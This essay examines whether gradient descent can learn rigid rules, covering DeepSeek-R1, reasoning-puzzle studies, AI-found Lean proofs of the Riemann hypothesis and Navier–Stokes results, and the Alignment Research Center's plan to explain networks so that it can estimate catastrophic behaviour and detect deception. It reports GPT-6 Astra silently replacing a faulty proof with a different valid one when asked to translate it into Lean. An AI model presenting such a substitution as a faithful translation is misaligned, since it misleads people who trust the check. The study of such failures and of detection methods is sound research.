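The best-known documented case comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models, and the first, R1-Zero, is the cleaner test. DeepSeek started from a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and skipped the usual stage of training on worked examples. According to a survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), one part of the reward was for accuracy, checked by matching the answer or running the code, and the other was for marking off the reasoning in the required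 format. Neither part assessed the reasoning itself.

On problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose during this training from 15.6% to 77.9%. At 15.6%, the pretrained model already solved enough problems to give the training correct answers to reinforce.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, especially English and Chinese. For the main model, DeepSeek-R1, the company therefore used several stages:

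1. It trained the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning.
2. It applied reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards for accuracy, format and keeping to one language.
3. It had the model write many solutions, kept the best, mixed them with material on other subjects, and trained on the resulting 800,000 or so examples.
4. It applied reinforcement learning again, this time with extra rewards from networks trained to predict human preferences.

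R1-Zero is strong evidence that gradient descent can improve multi-step reasoning when no one supplies the steps. It is weaker evidence that the steps are sound, because the reward depended on the final answer. A guess at a true-or-false question earns the reward half the time, and GPT-3 had often reached the correct product despite errors in its working. A proof checker is a stricter test because it rejects any proof with an invalid step.

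### New abilities or better use of old ones

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues argued that this kind of training mostly helps a model use abilities it already has. They tested models before and after reinforcement learning, giving each model many tries at a problem and counting the problem as solved if any try succeeded. The number of tries affects how the models compare.

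| | Success per try, problem A | Success per try, problem B | Average with one try | Almost certainly solved within 500 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | A and B |
| After training | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | A only |

Training has tripled the score on a single try, but the model can no longer solve problem B. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern in real models. The trained models did better with a few tries, but the original models caught up when given many. The range of problems that a model could solve often narrowed as training went on. The original models could already produce the solutions that the trained models wrote. Six popular training algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did add new patterns of reasoning.

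A softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so a pretrained model could in principle write any possible proof. The claim that a solution is already in the model is therefore informative only if it means the model can produce that solution in a practical number of tries. If further training raises a solution's probability from one in a billion to one in two, it has made the solution available in practice for the first time.

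The choice of problems also matters. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for the opposite conclusion when training follows a curriculum, or planned order of problems. The earlier idea of revealing part of a solution shows how a curriculum could work. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time, it succeeds once in 10 billion tries. If the trainer reveals the first nine steps, it succeeds once in ten. Once the model has learned the last step, the trainer can hide the ninth as well, and so on back to the start. The model then has to find only one new step at a time, but the trainer needs a full solution to reveal.

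The dispute has limited bearing on the objection, because if checked rewards only bring out reasoning that was already in the pretrained model, then gradient descent still produced that reasoning, during pretraining. Yue and colleagues cast doubt on how far training on checked answers can take a model beyond what it learned in pretraining.

### Puzzles that can be made longer

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) tested whether reasoning models follow exact rules when problems get longer. It used four puzzles whose size, N, can increase while the rules stay the same. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves N disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

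The researchers compared models that reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1, with similar models that don't, such as DeepSeek-V3. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and wrote less. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds scored zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened by ten disks, and putting the solution method in the prompt made little difference.

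Small errors add up over 1,023 moves, which could explain part of the collapse but not all of it, because models also fail on much shorter puzzles. The reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, almost every time but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11.

A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), argued that the tests were flawed because some of the puzzles had no solution, the models hit limits on output length, and the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Its acknowledgments credit Claude Opus, an AI model, with most of the writing. The first point identifies a scoring error, since no one can solve an impossible puzzle. The force of the second depends on the number of disks. At ten tokens a move, 15 disks need about 330,000 tokens, more than the models were allowed, but ten disks need only about 10,000. Output limits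 therefore explain the failures on the largest towers better than the failures that first appeared on smaller ones.

The *Comment* also recommended accepting solutions in other forms, to separate knowing a method from carrying it out. The Tower of Hanoi has a short exact solution: move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest disk, then move the others on top of it, using the same method for each smaller stack. A model that writes this as a program has produced a rule that works for any number of disks, and a computer can make the moves. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models in early 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures in writing, but it is a poor test of whether they could produce the rule, because it asked for a list of moves.

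### Test scores in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, OpenAI said that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold* (2025) reports that the model worked in ordinary language, under the competition's time limits and without a proof checker or other tools. Three former medallists graded its proofs. OpenAI attributed the result to general advances in reinforcement learning and to more computation while the model was answering, but gave few details.

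Newer models score close to the maximum on much harder tests. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Such a high score is hard to get with simple shortcuts, because each problem requires a long argument and guesses rarely succeed. But the score measures only final answers, so it doesn't establish that every step was valid.

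ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules. (It is unrelated to the Alignment Research Center.) ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. The model scored 99.9% with a second harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

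The official ARC-AGI-3 harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress old material to save space. In one game, no leading model had passed the first of six levels with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with OpenAI's harness.

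Both harnesses used the same weights, so the gap cannot come from differences in the rules learned in training. But a model that loses its notes may have to work out the same rule again. The standard score is fairer for comparing companies, and by that score the model missed more than a third of the marks. The higher score is better evidence of what the trained weights can do with enough memory.

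### What a proof checker has confirmed

Mathematical proofs are the clearest examples of rigid explanations, and in the autumn of 2026 AI systems produced a great many of them. Some of these proofs are written in the programming language Lean, where a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones and rejects the proof if any step doesn't.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how far the prime numbers stray from their average spacing. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks:

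1. The statement was the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts had already vetted.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

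The first check needed human judgment because software cannot decide on its own whether the formal statement matches the problem people meant. On 25 November, a group at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo and Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked this version independently and found no errors.

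Other results from the same months have had very different amounts of checking.

| Result | What a computer has checked | What nobody has confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude, November) | The statement and the whole proof | A complete account in ordinary mathematical language |
| Breakdown of the Navier–Stokes fluid equations under an outside force (OpenAI, September) | A Lean proof of the result | That the accompanying written proof is right |
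| The same breakdown with no outside force (Buckmaster and Alpöge, November) | Not fully checkable, because a data file is missing | The result |
| Hundreds of results in many fields (OpenAI, 6 October) | Lean versions of about 42% of the main results | Most of the rest, and how many are new or important |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory in physics (OpenAI, 26 October) | Nothing public | The whole 1,147-page proof, which OpenAI has withheld |

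The October collection first contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. They came from about 4,000 problems, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that a result took, on average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version could contain errors. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). McBurnett (2026) writes in *After the heroes* that he downloaded all the Lean proofs and found them internally consistent, though he did not claim to understand them.

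The collection includes claims about famous problems, such as the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* noted at the time that mathematicians had not confirmed them. In late October, OpenAI also claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem, and proved the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the company released the model's output for both so that experts could start working out what the results mean.

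### When the written proof and the checked proof differ

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result, announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), as both a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found places where the paper claims more than the Lean code proves. In one lemma, the paper controls m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the Lean version needs m + 5 because it uses a different infinite sum. Elsewhere, the two use different arguments to reach different bounds. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof supports the theorem but does not guarantee the argument in the paper, though they do not say that the paper is wrong.

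They produced the same effect with school algebra. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted that proof but never checked the faulty one.

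A reward for code that Lean accepts would encourage this behaviour. The model would earn the reward for any valid proof of the statement, whether or not the proof followed the original argument, so the reward would not push it towards a faithful translation. Checked rewards can train a model to meet a rigid standard, but only if the check tests for that standard.

Mathematicians also disagree about whether a proof that nobody understands explains anything. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts of the argument that Claude had worked out. In Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, the number theorist Frank Calegari calls proof and understanding "two quite different things". De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (2026) that a proof has to be intelligible to people and give them insight, a standard that Lean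 code alone does not meet.

The objection defines explanation more narrowly, as a chain of exact rules, and the Lean proof fits that definition. People may also come to understand the proof. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a 15-step account by Rubinstein of the core of the argument, and two much longer reconstructions in ordinary mathematical language. AI did much of the work on the reconstructions, which people have not yet fully reviewed.

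### Rules in the weights and rules on the page

Gradient descent adjusted the model's weights a little at a time, rather than the proofs themselves, which are rigid. The model then wrote proofs, and a checker rejected the bad ones. The network for addition modulo 113 is a different achievement, because its rule is in its weights and it gives the right answers in a single pass with nothing to correct it.

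When a checker tests every step, a model can produce a correct proof even if its weights are only nearly right. Suppose the model proposes a valid and useful next step 20% of the time, and a perfect checker rejects everything else. The model then needs about five proposals per step, so a proof of 1,000 steps takes about 5,000 proposals and contains no errors. If slightly worse weights cut the rate to 10%, the proof takes about 10,000 proposals and is still correct.

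Without checking, the Riemann proof would have been almost impossible to write. If each of its 17 million lines had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the whole proof would be correct about once in 24 million attempts. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* likewise contrasts AI models, which are statistical and imprecise, with Lean's checker, which is completely literal.

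A defender of the objection could reply that the search found the proofs, and gradient descent only trained the model that guided it. This is partly right because sampling and checking are discrete operations, like those of the constraint solvers that outdid gradient descent on small programs. But without a trained model, the search would have had almost no chance of success. According to The Week's *Proof*, OpenAI ran 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. If each agent had tested a new candidate proof every second, together they would have tested about 3.2 billion, fewer than the number of possible combinations of 32 yes-or-no choices. A long proof involves far more choices than that, so the model's weights must have ruled out nearly all the wrong ones in advance.

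Lean can confirm that a step is valid but not that it helps prove the theorem. The choice of which steps to try has to come from the model's weights or from a person, and in the Riemann case it came from both. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem, and Claude supplied key steps. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, said that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis combined many familiar ideas in a way that people had not managed. His first impression was that the Riemann proof was quite different.

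Few other subjects have a checker like Lean. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability behind these results doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. In medicine, for example, no program can verify a diagnosis line by line, so errors in the weights are more likely to reach the final answer.

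Studies of what happens inside large models suggest that their reasoning is less rigid than the proofs they write. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They used a method related to sparse autoencoders to find features in the model's activations and estimate how each affects the others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so it did take two steps within a single pass. But they also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin that skips the middle step, and both the two-step inference and this shortcut contributed to the answer.

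The same study looked at how the model adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the rough size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That is a correct and rigid explanation of why 36 + 59 = 95, but it does not describe what the network did.

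Lindsey and colleagues said that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so a model that can write a correct proof may still be unable to explain its own behaviour. A checker such as Lean tests only whether a conclusion follows, so it can't show how a network reached that conclusion.

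## 2022 to 2026: finding explanations of networks by gradient descent

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to use gradient descent to find explanations of how networks produce their answers, even for networks too large for people to analyse by hand. The objection is a bigger problem for this plan than for training language models, because here gradient descent has to find the explanation itself, not just a system that can write good proofs.

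### What ARC means by an explanation

ARC's 2025 post *Competing with sampling* describes an explanation as a formal object that may be as large as the network and need not be human-readable. A program called an estimator uses the explanation and the network's weights to calculate the network's average behaviour.

ARC mainly wants to estimate how often a network would do something catastrophic. Suppose a detector flags an output only if three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a flag is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring that chance directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs on random inputs, but about three million runs are enough to measure the three probabilities separately and multiply them.

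The estimate has to be mechanistic, so it can't assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network takes 20 bits, and a first look at its structure suggests an average output of 0, but it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1, while a mechanistic estimate would be 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because nothing yet links those 100 inputs to the rest. If the network always outputs 1, the explanation has to show why.

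A small circuit shows what such a reason might look like. The circuit outputs 1 when "x₁ and x₂" and "x₂ and x₃" are both true. Each part is true a quarter of the time, so an estimate that treats them as independent gives 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because x₂ appears in both parts. An explanation could include the fact that the parts share an input, and the estimator could use it to correct the estimate.

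ARC now expects more of an explanation than it did in 2022. Back then, it wanted explanations specific enough to show whether a network predicts a smiling face on camera because it predicts that a person will be there or because it predicts that someone will tamper with the camera. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the current aim as an exhaustive account of what a network has learned. Under this standard, an explanation can no longer leave out a logical rule that the network has learned.

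### Searching for both at once

In 2022 Christiano gave an argument for why the search might be feasible. It starts from the assumption that an explanation needs no more adjustable numbers than the network does, and considers three ways of searching:

1. **Random search.** If a network consists of b yes-or-no choices, blind guessing takes up to about 2^b tries to find it. An explanation with no more than b choices takes no more tries.
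2. **Local search.** This method tries small random changes to the network and keeps those that lower the loss. Suppose a good explanation exists before each change, and updating it takes a change no larger than the one to the network. Finding the update then takes no longer than finding the change.
3. **Gradient descent.** Christiano found this harder to analyse, but thought that an argument for local search would very plausibly extend to it.

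Searching step by step greatly reduces the number of candidates to consider. If training takes 1,000 steps and each changes the explanation by 10 bits, the search has to consider at most 1,024 candidates per step, or about a million in total. Finding all 10,000 bits at once could take 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ tries.

The objection applies to the claim about local search. A small change to a network might require a large change to its explanation, or the right update might have several parts that improve the explanation only once they are all in place.

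The three-unit parity network from earlier shows that the first problem can depend on how someone writes the explanation. As the weight w rises from 0 to 1, an explanation that names a rule has to jump from two-bit to three-bit parity at some point. But the formula for the network's error, ½(1 − w)², is right throughout. If w rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the estimated error falls from 0.125 to 0.08. Once someone has found the formula, which is the hard part, updating the explanation only means copying the new value of w.

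### The glider exception

Christiano thought that an explanation can be larger than what it explains. His example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell becomes live if it has exactly three. ARC estimates that the rules can be written in about 200 bits, but explaining a regularity in the results might require a particular pattern of 250 cells.

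The best-known moving pattern is the glider, a group of five live cells that shifts one cell diagonally every four steps. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* uses the glider as a simple example of a hidden structure that explains correlations in sensor readings. Two distant sensors might tend to detect live cells a fixed time apart because gliders travel between them.

A glider is as rigid as a logical rule. If you remove any one of its five live cells, the remaining pattern doesn't travel, so a search that scores patterns by how far they travel gives any four of the cells a score of zero.

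Christiano did not expect gradient descent to find gliders while it learned the rules of the game. He proposed a separate search that needs no more computation than running the game. Gliders can cause a noticeable correlation only if they often form by chance. A glider with a border of dead cells fits in a block of 25 cells, and a random block matches one particular arrangement about once in 34 million tries. If a simulation is large enough to produce many gliders, a random search of similar size will probably find one.

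He therefore limited the compute for finding an explanation to the compute needed to find *and run* the network. He proposed the separate search because of the explanation's size, not its rigidity, but it would work for rigid patterns too. However, it helps only with structures that arise by chance while the network runs. Training puts logical rules into a network's weights, and a random search would be very unlikely to find a long one. For such rules, the plan still depends on the search that runs alongside training.

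### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC stated more exactly what an explanation has to achieve. The matching sampling principle is a conjecture that, with the right explanation, a mechanistic estimate can always be at least about as good as random sampling. It uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| M_θ | A network with architecture M and weights θ |
| x | A random input |
| c | A second random input, called the context, which stays fixed while x varies |
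| π | The explanation |
| G | The estimator for architecture M |
| ε | The tolerance, which sets how accurate the estimate must be |

The principle says that every architecture M has an estimator G, and that all weights θ have an explanation π whose length is at most a fixed multiple of the length of θ. For every tolerance ε, the estimate G(θ, π, c, ε) must meet three conditions:

1. It takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
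2. Its error satisfies

average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])² ≤ ε² × average over c of Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]

3. It is mechanistic.

E_x is the average over x and Var_x is the variance. The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples. If ε = 0.01, the estimator may take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network, and its typical error must be at most 1% of the standard deviation of the network's output.

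The context rules out a trivial explanation that only contains the network's average output. With 100-bit contexts, there are about 10³⁰ different averages to estimate, far too many to list in the explanation.

An explanation doesn't have to account for everything. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, although its structure suggests 50%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If only the first 10 bits affect the output, the extra zeros may be a coincidence. The explanation then only has to identify those 10 bits, and the estimator can check all 1,024 of their possible settings itself.

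This version of the principle says only that good explanations exist. In the "train and explain" version, a training algorithm T produces the weights θ = T(s) from a random seed s, which fixes the starting weights and the choice of training data. An explaining algorithm E produces the explanation π = E(s) from the same seed, taking at most a fixed multiple of T's running time. The error condition is the same, except that it also averages over s. If E takes as long as T, finding the explanation doubles the total computation, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

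Because E has the seed, it can follow the whole training run. But the principle doesn't require E to use gradient descent. Even if gradient descent can't find rigid explanations, another method might find them in the time allowed. Christiano's hope that gradient descent will find them is a further assumption.

### Results for random and trained networks

ARC has made the most progress on networks with random weights. For example, if the input to a single ReLU follows a standard normal distribution, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Anyone can calculate this without running the ReLU. Averaging 10,000 random runs would give the same figure to within about 0.006.

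For larger networks, ARC uses a method called cumulant propagation. Cumulants are statistics that include means, variances and correlations between two or more quantities. The method starts with the cumulants of the inputs, estimates those of the first layer, and continues layer by layer to the output. It can't track every correlation, because a layer of 1,000 neurons has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples. With as much compute as 10 million runs of the network, the method mainly tracks means and correlations between pairs. It needs the compute of more than a billion runs to include triples.

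In 2025 ARC reported that this method matched sampling in experiments on random multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain networks with several layers. ARC also said it had a sketch of a proof. In a later overview for ARC, Mike Winer describes the method as more efficient than sampling on average over random weights. ARC is also running a contest to improve the method, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

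ARC can also estimate how often random true-or-false values satisfy a random logical formula. If a formula has 10 clauses with three alternatives each, each clause has a 7/8 chance of being true. Treating the clauses as independent gives an estimate of (7/8)¹⁰, or about 26%, for the whole formula, and a better estimate accounts for the variables they share. So rigid rules alone don't stop the estimator from working. But random formulas and random networks contain no learned structure, and their explanations can be empty, so these results test the estimator but not the search for explanations.

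In the first work on trained networks, ARC studied a very simple case, a network with one very wide hidden layer in which gradient descent trains only the second layer of weights. Cumulant propagation may fail here because training can make complicated correlations more important than simple ones, so the explanation instead consists of tables of numbers that describe the network's function as a polynomial. ARC believed it could learn these tables while the network trained. In 2025 it could turn them into an estimate when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but it was still looking for an efficient method for less extreme cases.

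This is the closest ARC has come to learning an explanation alongside a network. But the tables contain continuous values, so a slightly wrong entry causes little error. The work therefore provides little evidence about explanations that contain rigid rules.

Winer acknowledges that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial case of identifying learned structure and using it to improve an estimate. He says that continued failure to find good examples would be a "huge red flag". Most of the small AlgZoo networks also remain unexplained.

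### From reasoning models to their explanations

Winer's overview does not discuss whether rigid, logical structure is a special problem for gradient descent, but Christiano's broader argument suggests a reply. Mathematicians have found thousands of surprising patterns and reliably explained them, all by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complex behaviour, so perhaps it can also find the explanations for that behaviour. It has produced language models that can write long proofs, so it can evidently find systems that reason.

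Two features of training a network plausibly carry over to finding its explanation. The first is limited size, since any rules a network has learned must fit in its weights. ARC argues that a network with much more structure than its size allows would be an "outrageous coincidence". The second is gradual growth, as in the development of the algorithm for addition modulo 113. An explanation built during training could follow the same changes.

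It is less clear that the search for explanations has a suitable loss. A language model has a correct answer to learn from at every word of its training text, but nobody has a collection of correct explanations. The loss could compare the estimator's figures with the network's measured behaviour, but a second network trained to imitate the first could score well without containing any explanation of that behaviour.

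The requirement that estimates be mechanistic is supposed to exclude such imitations. But ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", and gradient descent needs a loss that a computer can calculate. A possible solution is to design the estimator so that it can only make deductions, whatever explanation it receives, in which case the loss would only have to measure accuracy. ARC has built estimators of this kind for random networks, but not yet for networks with complex learned structure.

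### When partial explanations earn no credit

Gradient descent also works only if partly right explanations score better than useless ones. This is the objection's third premise, applied to explanations instead of networks.

In the small circuit above, the estimator can easily include only part of the correlation from the shared input x₂. Let λ be the fraction it includes, from 0 to 1. The estimate is then 1/16 + λ/16, and its squared error is ((1 − λ)/16)². The error falls steadily as λ rises, so gradient descent leads to λ = 1.

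Parity can remove this slope. Suppose a network computes the parity of the same 20 bits in two different ways, writing each result as +1 or −1, and multiplies the results. The product is always +1. For each bit, an explanation can either include the fact that both calculations use it or treat its two appearances as independent. If the explanation treats even one bit's appearances as independent, the product it predicts averages 0.

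| Shared bits noted | Estimated average | True average | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 of 20 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 19 of 20 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 of 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This explanation is rigid in the objection's sense. Giving each bit its own λ creates only a very small slope, because the estimate is then a product of 20 values, like a long formula in product logic.

Christiano's parallel search could avoid this problem for a rigid explanation by growing the explanation along with the network. Suppose training adds the 20 bits to both calculations one at a time. After the first bit, the explanation needs to include only one shared bit. Each later stage adds one more, and the estimate is right again as soon as the search finds it. The search needs at most 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 tests, compared with about a million possible explanations of the finished network.

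But training may not add parts one at a time. In the idealised parity network that Barak and colleagues studied, all the relevant weights grew together. An explanation of such a network might have to change in many places at once.

Another way to give partial credit is to score the explanation on the network's internal values as well as its output. In the example, the explanation could earn credit for showing that the two running products agree after one bit, then after two, and so on. Written reasoning steps make parity learnable for much the same reason. Someone still has to decide which internal values to score, or find a way to choose them automatically.

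ARC's current idea for describing structure may make it harder to give partial credit. Its best guess is that structure should take the form of compression, meaning a shorter description from which a computer can quickly rebuild the network. Winer gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned board games without a training set. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed can reproduce AlphaZero, but only by repeating the whole training run. Longer programs might reproduce it faster, and an explanation might consist of a series of such programs.

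Gradient descent had difficulty finding programs in the earlier search experiments. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC says it is unclear whether an explaining process would have enough time to find the compression while the network trains.

### Why ARC wants to watch training

Analysing the finished network might be hopeless even if it has a simple explanation. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond what the program does. If someone scrambled a network's weights in this way, no efficient method could recover the original algorithm from them.

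Multiplication is a simpler example of how information can become hard to recover. Someone who sees only the number 11,413 has to search for its factors, while someone who watched the calculation knows that they are 101 and 113. When the factors are primes hundreds of digits long, nobody knows how to find them efficiently on an ordinary computer. Winer argues that ARC should likewise record structure as training adds it to the weights.

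In an exchange about *Returning to ARC*, a commenter called the plan a bet on P = NP, the conjecture that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Christiano replied that the plan might well fail but "isn't really related to P=NP". The train-and-explain principle supports his reply, since it implies only that we can find an explanation for a network that training has already found, given the full training history. It doesn't imply that we can find every explanation a computer could check.

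The drawback is that the explaining process needs the training history. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, points out that a company might be building on a base model it trained years earlier. ARC might then have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

### Matolcsi's doubts and Christiano's replies

ARC's blog recommends a 2025 series of posts in which Matolcsi examines obstacles to ARC's plan. He worried most about facts that a network simply picks up from its data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and nothing in the weights explains those events. An explanation has to take some such facts as given. But if it also takes "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, it can't be used to detect a model that is only pretending.

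Matolcsi also doubted that the search would look for the right things. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning that gravity causes both. The search could waste compute rediscovering Newton's theory if the loss rewards deeper explanations, but otherwise it might miss a deeper cause that matters, such as a plan to deceive.

One reply compared this to the training of language models. Nobody specifies which facts a language model should memorise and which it should derive from general principles, yet lowering the loss produces a useful balance. A well-chosen loss might do the same for explanations. Matolcsi answered that a language model's loss only has to reward better predictions, while the hardest part of choosing a loss for explanations is making sure that they cover deception even when it doesn't affect the model's performance.

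Christiano responded in 2026 that ARC had changed its approach. When a system is purely computational, with no data from the outside world, ARC now aims to explain everything the system has learned. For example, if losing its queen makes a chess program 96.2% less likely to win against a given opponent, ARC wants to calculate that percentage more accurately than playing out games would.

He also thinks it is no longer necessary to choose which behaviours to explain. A network with a trillion weights would have a single explanation of about the same size, which the estimator could use to answer typical questions about the network. Small details that follow no pattern could be left out of the explanation, because the estimator could work them out by running for longer.

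For networks trained on real data, ARC would first learn facts about the data and then explain the network's behaviour assuming those facts are true. It would prefer simple facts, such as that "Obama" follows "Barack". The claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so ARC expects the search to find an explanation for good behaviour rather than include it among the assumed facts. Christiano has not yet tested this part of the plan, and considers explaining purely computational systems more urgent.

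These replies clarify the plan but also make it more vulnerable to the objection. ARC had previously been willing to treat some logical facts, such as the value of a queen in chess, as regularities that needed no explanation. If the search fails to explain a rigid rule, ARC can no longer say that the rule needs no explanation.

### Chess programs and the odds of success

Another commenter asked what an explanation of a chess program would look like. Christiano said that it should let someone predict how often one program beats another from a given position, using less computation than playing the games. He expects gradient descent to learn the explanations for neural networks, but people would have to write part of the explanation for a handwritten chess program themselves. He conjectures that this would not be much harder than designing the program.

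He therefore separates the two cases by how the program was produced, not by how rigid its rules are. If gradient descent produced a network that uses an exact algorithm, such as the one for addition modulo 113, his conjecture implies that a similar search can find the explanation. So far, people have had to do much of the work of finding such explanations, including discovering that the modular addition network used waves.

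The distinction also matters for language models that use tools. If a model gets an answer by running a program that a person wrote, the model's training history doesn't show why the program works. By Christiano's reasoning, people might have to supply that part of the explanation themselves.

Matolcsi's main evidence that explanations can be found is the history of mathematics. This gives only limited support to the hope that gradient descent can find them, because mathematicians can invent new concepts when the existing ones fail, while gradient descent is restricted to the form of explanation its designers chose. Matolcsi is also less sure that every pattern has a simple reason. He cites the Hadamard conjecture, which concerns the existence of certain square grids of +1s and −1s. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but he and his colleagues could not find a simple argument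 for it.

Christiano's less-than-even odds concern only how hard it is to find explanations. He thinks it very likely that all computational behaviour has a good explanation. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. Matolcsi put the chance of success at roughly zero and left ARC because of his doubts.
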